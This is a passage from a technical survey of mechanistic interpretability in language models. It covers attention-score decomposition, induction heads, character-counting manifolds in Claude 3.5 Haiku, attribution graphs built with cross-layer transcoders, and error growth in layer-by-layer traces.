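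The units that attention compares can be subspaces of a few dimensions as well as single directions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split a head's query-key space into such subspaces and attribute high scores to queries and keys that align within one of them. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) also look for low-dimensional features that some components write into tokens and that cause a head to attend to those tokens.

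### What the softmax changes

The score is a sum over pairs, but the attention weight is not:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose there are only two positions with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. A feature pair that adds 2 to the first position's score raises its weight to 0.88. A second pair that adds another 2 raises it to 0.98. Either pair alone would have added 0.38, but together they add 0.48. A third such pair would add less than 0.02. A pair's effect on the weight therefore depends on all the other pairs, including those at other positions, so a token can lose attention even when none of its own features has changed.

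We can still get an exact sum by comparing two positions:

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

This explains why the head attended to $j$ rather than $k$. Terms that are equal at both positions cancel. In the example, the two contributions of 0.4 occur at every English word, so in a wholly English text they don't affect where the head attends. A list of the largest terms in a single score can therefore include terms that have no effect on which position the head attends to.

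### Induction heads

An induction head continues a phrase that has occurred before. After "Aunt Sally … Aunt", it makes "Sally" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers, because the only link between the two words is that "Sally" came right after "Aunt" earlier.

Give each token $x$ a vector $e_x$, with all these vectors at right angles and of length one. A head in an early layer attends to the previous position and copies its token through a matrix $P = W_O W_V$, which moves the token vectors into a separate subspace without changing their lengths or angles. Position $j$ then holds

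$$h_j = e_{x_j} + P\, e_{x_{j-1}}$$

For "Sally", the second term is the feature "follows Aunt". Now let the later head have $W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt d = c\,P^\top$. Its score is

$$s_{ij} = c\; e_{x_i} \cdot e_{x_{j-1}}$$

which is $c$ if the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The later head's value and output matrices read $e_{x_j}$, the token's own identity, and write a direction that raises the logit of that token.

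The longer the text, the larger the strength $c$ must be for the match to get most of the attention. With one match among 100 positions, $c = 4$ gives the match a weight of only 0.36, while $c = 8$ gives it 0.97.

If the text mentions Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary, the formula gives both names the same score. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B select among such candidates in different ways, depending on the context.

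### Tracing attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applied the expansion into feature pairs to a production model. Their earlier attribution graphs record how features influence each other but take the attention weights as given. For a prompt ending in "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph showed a strong link from the earlier token "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but did not explain why the model attended to that token.

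Their method has two parts. For a given head and pair of positions, they list the terms of the score by size. To find out which heads to examine, they calculate how much of a link between two features passes through each head:

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(w_t^\top W_O W_V w_s\big)\, A_{ij}$$

Here $s$ is the source feature at position $j$ and $t$ the target feature at position $i$. The method uses sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer of heads. A link across ten layers, each with 32 heads and the option of skipping the layer, could take about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ routes, which is too many to list. However, links through MLPs are no longer linear under this method, so they may hold only near the prompt studied.

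In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the keys of the selected heads, which made up about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

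This is looser than the textbook mechanism, which matches exact tokens. Even the earlier step, which marks "Sally" as following "Aunt", relies on a match between "first name" features and "title before a name" features. However, the analysis ignored position, which should matter when a text contains several names with titles.

An attention head can also match several pairs of features at once. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the feature "Mary" matched "token after Mary", and the feature "name of aunt or uncle" separately matched itself. The cross terms between these two matches were weak, so a single pair of directions could not describe the head's behaviour.

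The most informative case is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the question says red. In both versions, features on "banana" feed into the verdict, and the differences between them do not explain the answer. What differs is which heads carry the information:

- "Concordance" heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and write a feature for plausible properties.
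- "Discordance" heads attend to "banana" when the colour does not fit, and write a feature for discordant statements.

The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the first group and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" does the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$. The researchers did not find clear evidence in either task that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one.

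Two other cases had partial explanations. When the model gives the opposite of "petit" in French, some heads match "opposite" features in the query with adjective features in the key. Weakening the "opposite" features made the model predict synonyms such as "faible" instead of "grand". In a multiple-choice question, heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. It is unclear how the model computes that feature, because much of the relevant input comes from parts of the activations that the autoencoders did not reconstruct.

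The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights. It can show what lowered the scores of other positions, but someone has to look for this by hand. Many current models also rotate queries and keys based on position, so the virtual weight of a feature pair depends on the distance between the two tokens. A name such as "concordance head" describes what the head does on the prompts studied, which may be only part of its role.

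### Splitting scores by component instead of by feature

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, split attention scores without learning any features. Instead, they split each activation into the outputs of the embedding and of earlier heads and MLPs. They also write attention and MLPs in the same form,

$$\phi(S)\,U$$

In attention, $S$ contains the scores, $\phi$ is the softmax, and $U$ contains the values at each position. In an MLP, $S$ contains the inputs to the neurons, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U$ contains the neurons' output weights. The method starts from a logit and works backwards, dividing credit among the components that supplied each query, key and value.

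This avoids the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, but it identifies only which component matters, not which feature the component wrote. Chen and colleagues tested it on a task for which Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found the responsible heads in 2023, using interventions. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads suppress it, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

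| Known connection | Median rank among earlier heads | Cases where the method found it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads to keys of induction heads | 3 | 98% |
| Induction heads to values of S-inhibition heads | 2 | 96% |
| Duplicate-token heads to values of S-inhibition heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition heads to queries of name-mover heads | 1 | 100% |

The first row shows the two-step induction mechanism. The method also distinguishes between a head's inputs. For example, S-inhibition heads ranked only tenth for the keys of name-mover heads.

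The ranks leave out first-layer components, which received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated, so a large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters for the task. Chen and colleagues found that the known components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often on prompts without a repeated name than on prompts with one, while first-layer components appeared about as often on both.

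Their treatment of the softmax may be partly responsible. To measure how strongly one component affects a head, they use the standard deviation of its score contributions across positions, which ignores any constant added at every position. These measurements predicted the effects of removing components well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers in Pythia models of all sizes tested. But when dividing credit along a path, they use the raw contributions, so a component can receive credit for a constant that the softmax cancels. Splitting credit equally among queries, keys and values is also a convention, though they report that their results are stable under other choices.

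### How a model counts the characters in a line

In all these cases, the features that match are categories such as names or colours. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* investigates a head that compares two quantities instead. Given text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku learns within about three lines where to put the line breaks. It receives only tokens, so it must compute how many characters each line contains. In the main example, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

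The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Ten latents cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count grows. Two or three active latents at a time are enough to reconstruct the curve closely.

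Attention heads compute most of the character count. The outputs of five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and those of eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Each of these first-layer heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output estimates the count at about four characters per token, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. For example, a head that attends only to the line break for the first eight tokens would write an estimate of about 32 characters during those tokens. Each first-layer head's output varies along a nearly straight line, and the curve that represents the count appears only in the sum of the outputs.

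The line-break token stores the width of the previous line on a similar curve. "Boundary heads" compare the current count with this width by using the count as the query and the width as the key. In the residual stream, the cosine between the probe directions for count and width is at most about 0.25, and it is highest when the two numbers are equal. Multiplying the directions by a boundary head's query and key matrices raises the largest cosine to close to 1, and each count then best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

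A circle shows how this can work. Put count $i$ at angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta k$, and let the head rotate the count by $\theta\varepsilon$. The score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If both quantities were single numbers along one direction, the head would multiply them. The table uses $\theta = 2°$ and $\varepsilon = 5$.

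| Count $i$ | Width $k$ | Characters left | Product $ik$ | Score on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | 4,500 | −0.17 |

The product is higher with 55 characters left than with 5 left on the shorter line, so no single threshold works.

This argument does not hold if the activations also contain a constant, because a head can then use $(i, 1)$ as the query and $(1, -k)$ as the key, which gives $i - k$ from one-dimensional counts. Resolution is a stronger argument for a curve. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need either very long vectors or very small steps, and layer normalisation makes long vectors less useful. One slow circle does not solve this either, since at 2° per character the score with six characters left is still 0.999. Faster circles in additional dimensions would make the peak sharper.

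The measured curve is close to such a combination of circles. Fourier components, which correspond to circles traversed at different speeds, explain at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components. This matters because the boundary head needs a linear map that shifts every point along the curve, and a generic curve has no such map.

One boundary head can't distinguish all the relevant distances, because its response rises and then falls. For example, one head's outputs were similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model has at least three such heads in the same layer with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all these distances.

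Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary in their combined space can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary computed from average activations predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Interventions on the count

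The researchers tested the account in several ways:

- They removed the directions that hold the character count from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.
- They replaced the average activation for 42 characters with that for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was sufficient to change whether the model broke the line.
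- They did the same for the two-dimensional representation of characters left, with similar results.
- They inserted "@@" into the text without changing the line length. In records of code changes, this string marks a place where counting might restart, and some counting heads attend to it there. In ordinary prose it drew the same heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

The last test is the most convincing, because the researchers derived it from what the heads do in another kind of text. They also tried 180 two-character strings, most of which had only a moderate effect. The strings that disrupted the prediction most also tended to divert the heads' attention. The replacement tests show that the model uses the count, but they do not test the rotation. The evidence for the rotation comes mainly from the weights.

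The account leaves out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, and how it handles words of more than one token.

### What single directions would miss

A linear probe predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could mislead someone into concluding that the count is represented by a single direction. The researchers started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. Such a probe reveals neither the rotation nor why the model needs several boundary heads.

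A description with many directions does better. In the pair expansion, a boundary head's strongest match was between "the current character count is 35–50" and "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". This match is correct and led the researchers to the mechanism. But with ten latents for each quantity, there are 100 pair weights, and you can't tell from the list that they all follow from one rotation. The researchers call this a "complexity tax". After finding one boundary head, they could also predict from the curve that there had to be others.

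It is less clear how common this geometry is. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the line-wrapping setup with open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found one-dimensional curves for quantities the model could compute from the token itself, and higher-dimensional or incoherent representations for quantities that required combining several positions. The twisting was 4 to 10 times stronger in the Qwen model than in the Gemma models, so the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be the usual one.

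## How is a computation traced from input to output?

A trace is a chain of relations between layers that begins with the tokens and ends with the logits. A relation between two layers helps explain an output only as part of such a chain. In its strictest form, a trace is a proof by induction over layers. The base case establishes which features the embedding carries. The induction step shows that if the features at one layer have their stated values, a stated relation gives the values of the features at the next layer. The last step gives the logits.

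### The argument layer by layer

Let $f_\ell$ be the feature functions chosen at layer $\ell$, for all token positions, and let $y_\ell(x)$ be the values that the trace assigns to them on the text $x$. The claim for layer $\ell$ is

$$f_\ell(h_\ell(x)) = y_\ell(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{D}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a stated set of texts. At layer 0 this is usually easy to check, because one can go through the embeddings of the whole vocabulary.

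The induction step needs a relation $R_\ell$ with

$$f_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1}(x)) = R_\ell\big(f_\ell(h_\ell(x))\big) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{D}$$

If the claim holds at layer $\ell$, it holds at layer $\ell+1$ with $y_{\ell+1} = R_\ell(y_\ell)$. Showing this is the hard part, because $R_\ell$ may use only the chosen features, while the network's layer takes the whole activation as input. If anything else in the activation affects the result, it must be included as a feature too. The relation must also cover features that stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses them.

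Induction over layers is a deduction. If the base case and all the steps hold on every text in $\mathcal{D}$, so does the conclusion. Philosophers also use "induction" to mean generalising from samples. If a relation held on 1,000 texts, we may expect it to hold on the next one, but we could be wrong. Induction over layers is also unrelated to induction heads.

Researchers usually support each step of a trace with samples, so in practice a trace combines the two kinds of induction. Suppose a trace has 18 steps and each fails on at most 1 per cent of texts. If the steps fail on different texts, the whole trace can fail on up to 18 per cent of texts.

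A trace of this kind is meant to describe the steps inside the model as well as predict its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also gives the right activations at each layer. An explanation can meet even the stricter condition and still contain a wrong relation, such as "$a$" in place of "$a$ and $b$" when the two features always occur together in $\mathcal{D}$. Finding the mistake requires testing the explanation on texts outside $\mathcal{D}$ or making a change inside the network.

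### Three steps with exact values

A toy model reads two tokens and predicts a third. It should raise the logit for "cone" only after "ice cream". The embedding at the first position carries a feature $a$, which is 1 if the token is "ice" and 0 otherwise. The embedding at the second position carries a feature $b$, which is 1 if the token is "cream" and 0 otherwise.

An attention head at the second position attends only to the first and copies $a$ into an unused direction, so the second position holds both $a$ and $b$. An MLP neuron then computes $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the "and" from earlier. The unembedding doubles $c$ to give the logit for "cone".

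| Text | $a$, after copying | $b$ | $c$ | Logit for "cone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice cream | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ice water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sour cream | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tap water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column follows from the ones to its left, so we can work out the output without looking at it. This single trace covers all four texts, but not "ice cold cream", because the stated relations don't include the head's behaviour on three tokens.

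### How errors grow along the chain

Real relations hold only approximately. Let $e_\ell$ be the largest error in the stated feature values at layer $\ell$. Suppose $R_\ell$ enlarges an error in its inputs by at most a factor $L$, and differs from what the network does by at most $\delta$ when its inputs are exact. Then

$$e_{\ell+1} \le L\, e_\ell + \delta$$

The first term is the old error after the relation has enlarged it, and the second is the new error.

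In the toy model, $L = 2$ is enough for every step. Copying leaves an error as it is. The "and" adds two inputs, so two errors of 0.05 can become one of 0.1, and the last step doubles whatever it receives. With $\delta = 0.05$ and no error in the embedding, the bounds after the three steps are

$$0.05, \qquad 2 \times 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, \qquad 2 \times 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.35$$

The logit for "cone" is therefore at least 1.65 after "ice cream" and at most 0.35 after the other texts, so the trace still separates "ice cream" from the others. The true error may be much smaller than these bounds allow. For example, if the only error is that the head copies 0.95 of $a$ instead of all of it, the logit after "ice cream" is 1.9.

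After $n$ steps from an exact start, the bound is

$$e_n \le \delta\, \frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

For $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error bound passes 50 after ten steps and 13,000 after eighteen, so it is useless for a deep model. For $L = 0.5$ and the same $\delta$, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the chain. The accuracy of a long trace therefore depends less on the error of each step than on whether later layers enlarge or shrink that error. Nobody has useful values of $L$ for the features of a large language model, so researchers measure the accumulated error instead.

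### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are the best-known traces of computation in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build one for a single prompt, using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

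$$z_k = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(U_k h_k), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the input to the MLP at layer $k$, the rows of $U_k$ are read directions, and the columns of $D_{k \to \ell}$ are write directions. Training makes $\hat{m}_\ell$ close to the true MLP output $m_\ell$ at every layer, and a penalty keeps most latents at zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

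One could replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and run the result as a separate model. For the 18-layer model, this replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy cases by picking prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, and the replacement is too inaccurate to use in place of the original.

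They therefore make a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model once, record its attention weights and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed. They also record what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and position,

$$\varepsilon_{\ell,i} = m_{\ell,i} - \hat{m}_{\ell,i}$$

and add it back as a constant. Each of these constants becomes an error node in the graph. The other nodes are the token embeddings, the active latents and the most likely output tokens.

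With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two latents is linear. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} r_t^\top J_\ell\, w_{s,\ell}$$

where $w_{s,\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the read direction of $t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all routes from one to the other through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into $t$, plus its bias if it has one, sum exactly to the number that $t$ compares with its threshold.

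For "ice cream" in the toy model, the graph has an edge of 1 from "ice" to $c$, an edge of 1 from "cream" to $c$, and an edge of 2 from $c$ to "cone". The bias of $c$ is $-1$, so its value is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the final stage is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, then

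$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

Taking absolute values can understate an input's importance. If a node receives 5, $-5$ and 1, the two large inputs cancel and the third accounts for the whole sum, yet its share is only $1/11$. Pruning may then delete the third input and keep the two that cancel.

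### Why the graph matches the model exactly

The corrected replacement has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on the prompt it was built for. This would be true with any transcoder, so it is not strong evidence for the graph.

The proof is by induction over layers. Both models start from the same embeddings. If they have the same residual stream before a layer, the attention heads add the same vectors, and the MLP stage adds $\hat{m} + \varepsilon = m$ in one model and $m$ in the other, so the streams are also the same after the layer. The argument doesn't depend on what the latents are. Even a transcoder whose latents were always zero would match perfectly, because the error nodes would supply the entire MLP output.

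Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In the inductive argument, they are extra premises that nobody has derived from the input. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained latents related to refusal, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace them back to the request.

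The match can also fail when the MLP's input changes. Suppose an MLP squares its input and a transcoder doubles the same input. At an input of 3, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error node is 3. If the error node stays fixed and the input changes to 4, the MLP gives 16, but the corrected transcoder gives $8 + 3 = 11$.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this effect by changing activations in both models and comparing the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong.

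The graphs did better at ranking effects. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. Mazur and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on an image generator, also removing latents from the original model, and found comparable accuracy. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, instead intervened on a model whose MLPs they had already replaced with transcoders. Such an experiment can confirm that a graph describes the replacement model, but it gives little information about the original.

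### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the tokens along paths with no error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging, across nodes, the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. *Circuit Tracing* introduced both scores, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them similarly.

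Take a graph in which the output receives 80 per cent of its input from one latent and 20 per cent from an error node. The latent receives 75 per cent from tokens and 25 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and the latent weight 0.8, which gives

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.78$$

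One published graph for the 18-layer model has almost the same scores, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. The graph for the same prompt scored 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer had a separate transcoder. Replacement drops much more than completeness because paths through separate transcoders have more steps, and each step could lead to an error node. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

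Shorter paths are easier to read but may leave out real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven latents, all representing Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to latents in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. If the original model does refresh its representation of Copenhagen at each layer, the shorter trace misdescribes what those layers do, even though it reaches the right output.

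*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for the open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These figures come from other models and prompts, so they do not show that the newer transcoders explain more. Scores can also depend on conversation length. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, both scores rose as conversations went from two to six turns, and the reason is unclear.

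Even a perfect score would show only that all the influence passes through latents, and would leave open the main question of whether the latents do what the original MLPs do.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The standard example of an attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then looked up the capital, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

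They grouped latents with related meanings by hand and found these connections:

- Latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas".
- Latents for "capital" activate latents that favour naming a capital.
- The "Texas" latents and the "say a capital" latents together activate latents that favour the word "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas, so the model seems to use both the path through Texas and the shortcut at once.

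The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting each group of features in the original model, setting the features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

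They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. When they inhibited the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This test is the most informative, because a model that relied only on the shortcut should have kept answering "Austin". It supports the step from state to capital. The evidence for the step from Dallas to Texas comes from inhibiting "Dallas". Neither test shows how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run, particularly as the researchers used unusually strong changes. Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required even larger ones.

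Some of the agreement was also unavoidable. The researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the direct effects of one latent on another must agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights. The indirect effects in later layers and the model's final output are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the output.

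The Dallas graph was also selected as an example of success. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the researchers found only a small part of the mechanism.

### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., ICLR 2025) traces a model's behaviour over a set of prompts instead of a single one. The nodes in its circuits are features from sparse autoencoders, which are applied to the residual stream and to the outputs of attention and MLP layers, and the autoencoders' errors. One of the tasks is subject–verb agreement, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after a plural subject, even if other words separate the subject from the verb.

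For each latent, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference would change if the latent took its value from a matching prompt with the other answer. The latents with the largest estimated effects, and the connections between them, formed the circuit. To check it, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

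where $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, measured with only the circuit intact, with the full model, and with every node set to its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with all nodes averaged and 1 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.25.

Fairly small circuits of latents recovered most of the model's preference, while circuits of neurons needed far more components to do the same. Marks and colleagues then interpreted even smaller circuits latent by latent, but these had low faithfulness. Their account of how the model finds the subject therefore explains only a minor part of its preference, and nobody has fully interpreted the larger circuits that recover most of it.

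Faithfulness also compares only outputs, so a circuit can score close to 1 even when the values at a middle layer are wrong. The score therefore cannot replace the separate steps of the inductive argument.

### When a small change switches latents

Attribution graphs and gradient estimates assume that the same latents stay active after a change. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on public sparse autoencoders, mostly TopK, for small Pythia models.

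Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents have scores of 1.00 and 0.99. Only the first is active. If a change at the previous layer lowers its score by 0.02, the second takes over:

$$(1.00,\ 0) \to (0,\ 0.99)$$

A graph that keeps the original selection predicts $(0.98,\ 0)$, which is hardly better than predicting no change. A shift of 0.02 in one score changed the latents by about 1.4, or 70 times as much. This factor can grow without limit as the two scores get closer, so no finite $L$ in the error bound covers this step. The same is true of the JumpReLU latents in cross-layer transcoders, which jump from zero to their threshold.

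In five pairs of TopK autoencoders at neighbouring layers, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change. In a pair of ordinary ReLU autoencoders, such latents accounted for only 5 per cent, because a ReLU latent's activation rises continuously from zero.

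Li proposes adding the predicted changes to all scores, including those of inactive latents, and then selecting the active latents again. For one pair, this reduced the median relative error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. However, when Li put the predicted latents back into the model, the more accurate prediction was worse at forecasting changes in the model's choice of verb form. The latents that switched on or off together changed the reconstructed activation by more than the actual change in the model.

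This suggests that many switches occur in the autoencoder's description rather than in the model's computation. A trace can therefore be right about the latents but wrong about the output, or the reverse. Li tested the output on only one task and one pair of autoencoders in a very small model, so we don't yet know how far this holds for cross-layer transcoders in large models.

### From one prompt to others

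A graph for one prompt shows at most that a claim about all texts in $\mathcal{D}$ holds for that prompt. On another prompt, the attention weights, the error nodes and the set of active latents can all differ. In the toy model, the graph for "ice water" doesn't contain $c$. To predict the output for "ice water" from the graph for "ice cream", we need to know the threshold of $c$ and have a reason to think that the head will again attend to the first token.

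The explanations of attention scores that Kamath and colleagues added to these graphs also apply to one prompt at a time.

Inactive latents can also matter. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and the names of well-known people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits these latents because they are inactive. The researchers saw them only when they compared the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

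Even the final steps of a computation can involve different latents on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The step that makes the model output "during" therefore has to be described with a list of latents, which may be incomplete for the next prompt.

Repeating the analysis on more prompts helps, but only slowly, since a handful of successes is weak evidence for a general claim. Another approach is to use the virtual weights, which do not depend on the prompt. Because many of them are interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two latents are active together:

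$$V_{ij}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

This removes connections between latents that are never active together. It also removes genuine connections where one latent always switches another off, such as the connection between the latents for a famous name and "can't answer".

There are only 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, few enough that Ameisen and colleagues could plot a latent's value on every one instead of sampling. To compute $36 + 59$, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size. A latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates latents for sums ending in 5, which combine with the approximate size to give 95.

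The trace needs an intermediate latent because no single latent that reads the two numbers separately can detect "the sum is 5". Before its threshold is applied, such a latent is constrained like an affine function of colour and shape, so its values for $1 + 4$ and $2 + 3$ have the same total as its values for $1 + 3$ and $2 + 4$. If it is active for both $1 + 4$ and $2 + 3$, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, which do not equal 5.

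Complete plots also exposed mistakes. The researchers had wrongly concluded from example texts that the latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" represented sums ending in 5. When they inhibited the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

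## Do interventions show that the network uses the features as the trace says?

A probe can read a feature perfectly from an activation even if nothing later in the network uses that feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example in which a language model is given one extra neuron with no outgoing weights. The neuron is 1 when the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. The new model behaves exactly like the old one on every text, but a probe can read gender from the extra neuron without error. Trained models often have such unused directions without anyone adding them.

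Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature during a run and checking how the output changes. Different ways of changing the feature can lead to different conclusions.

### Three kinds of intervention on one activation

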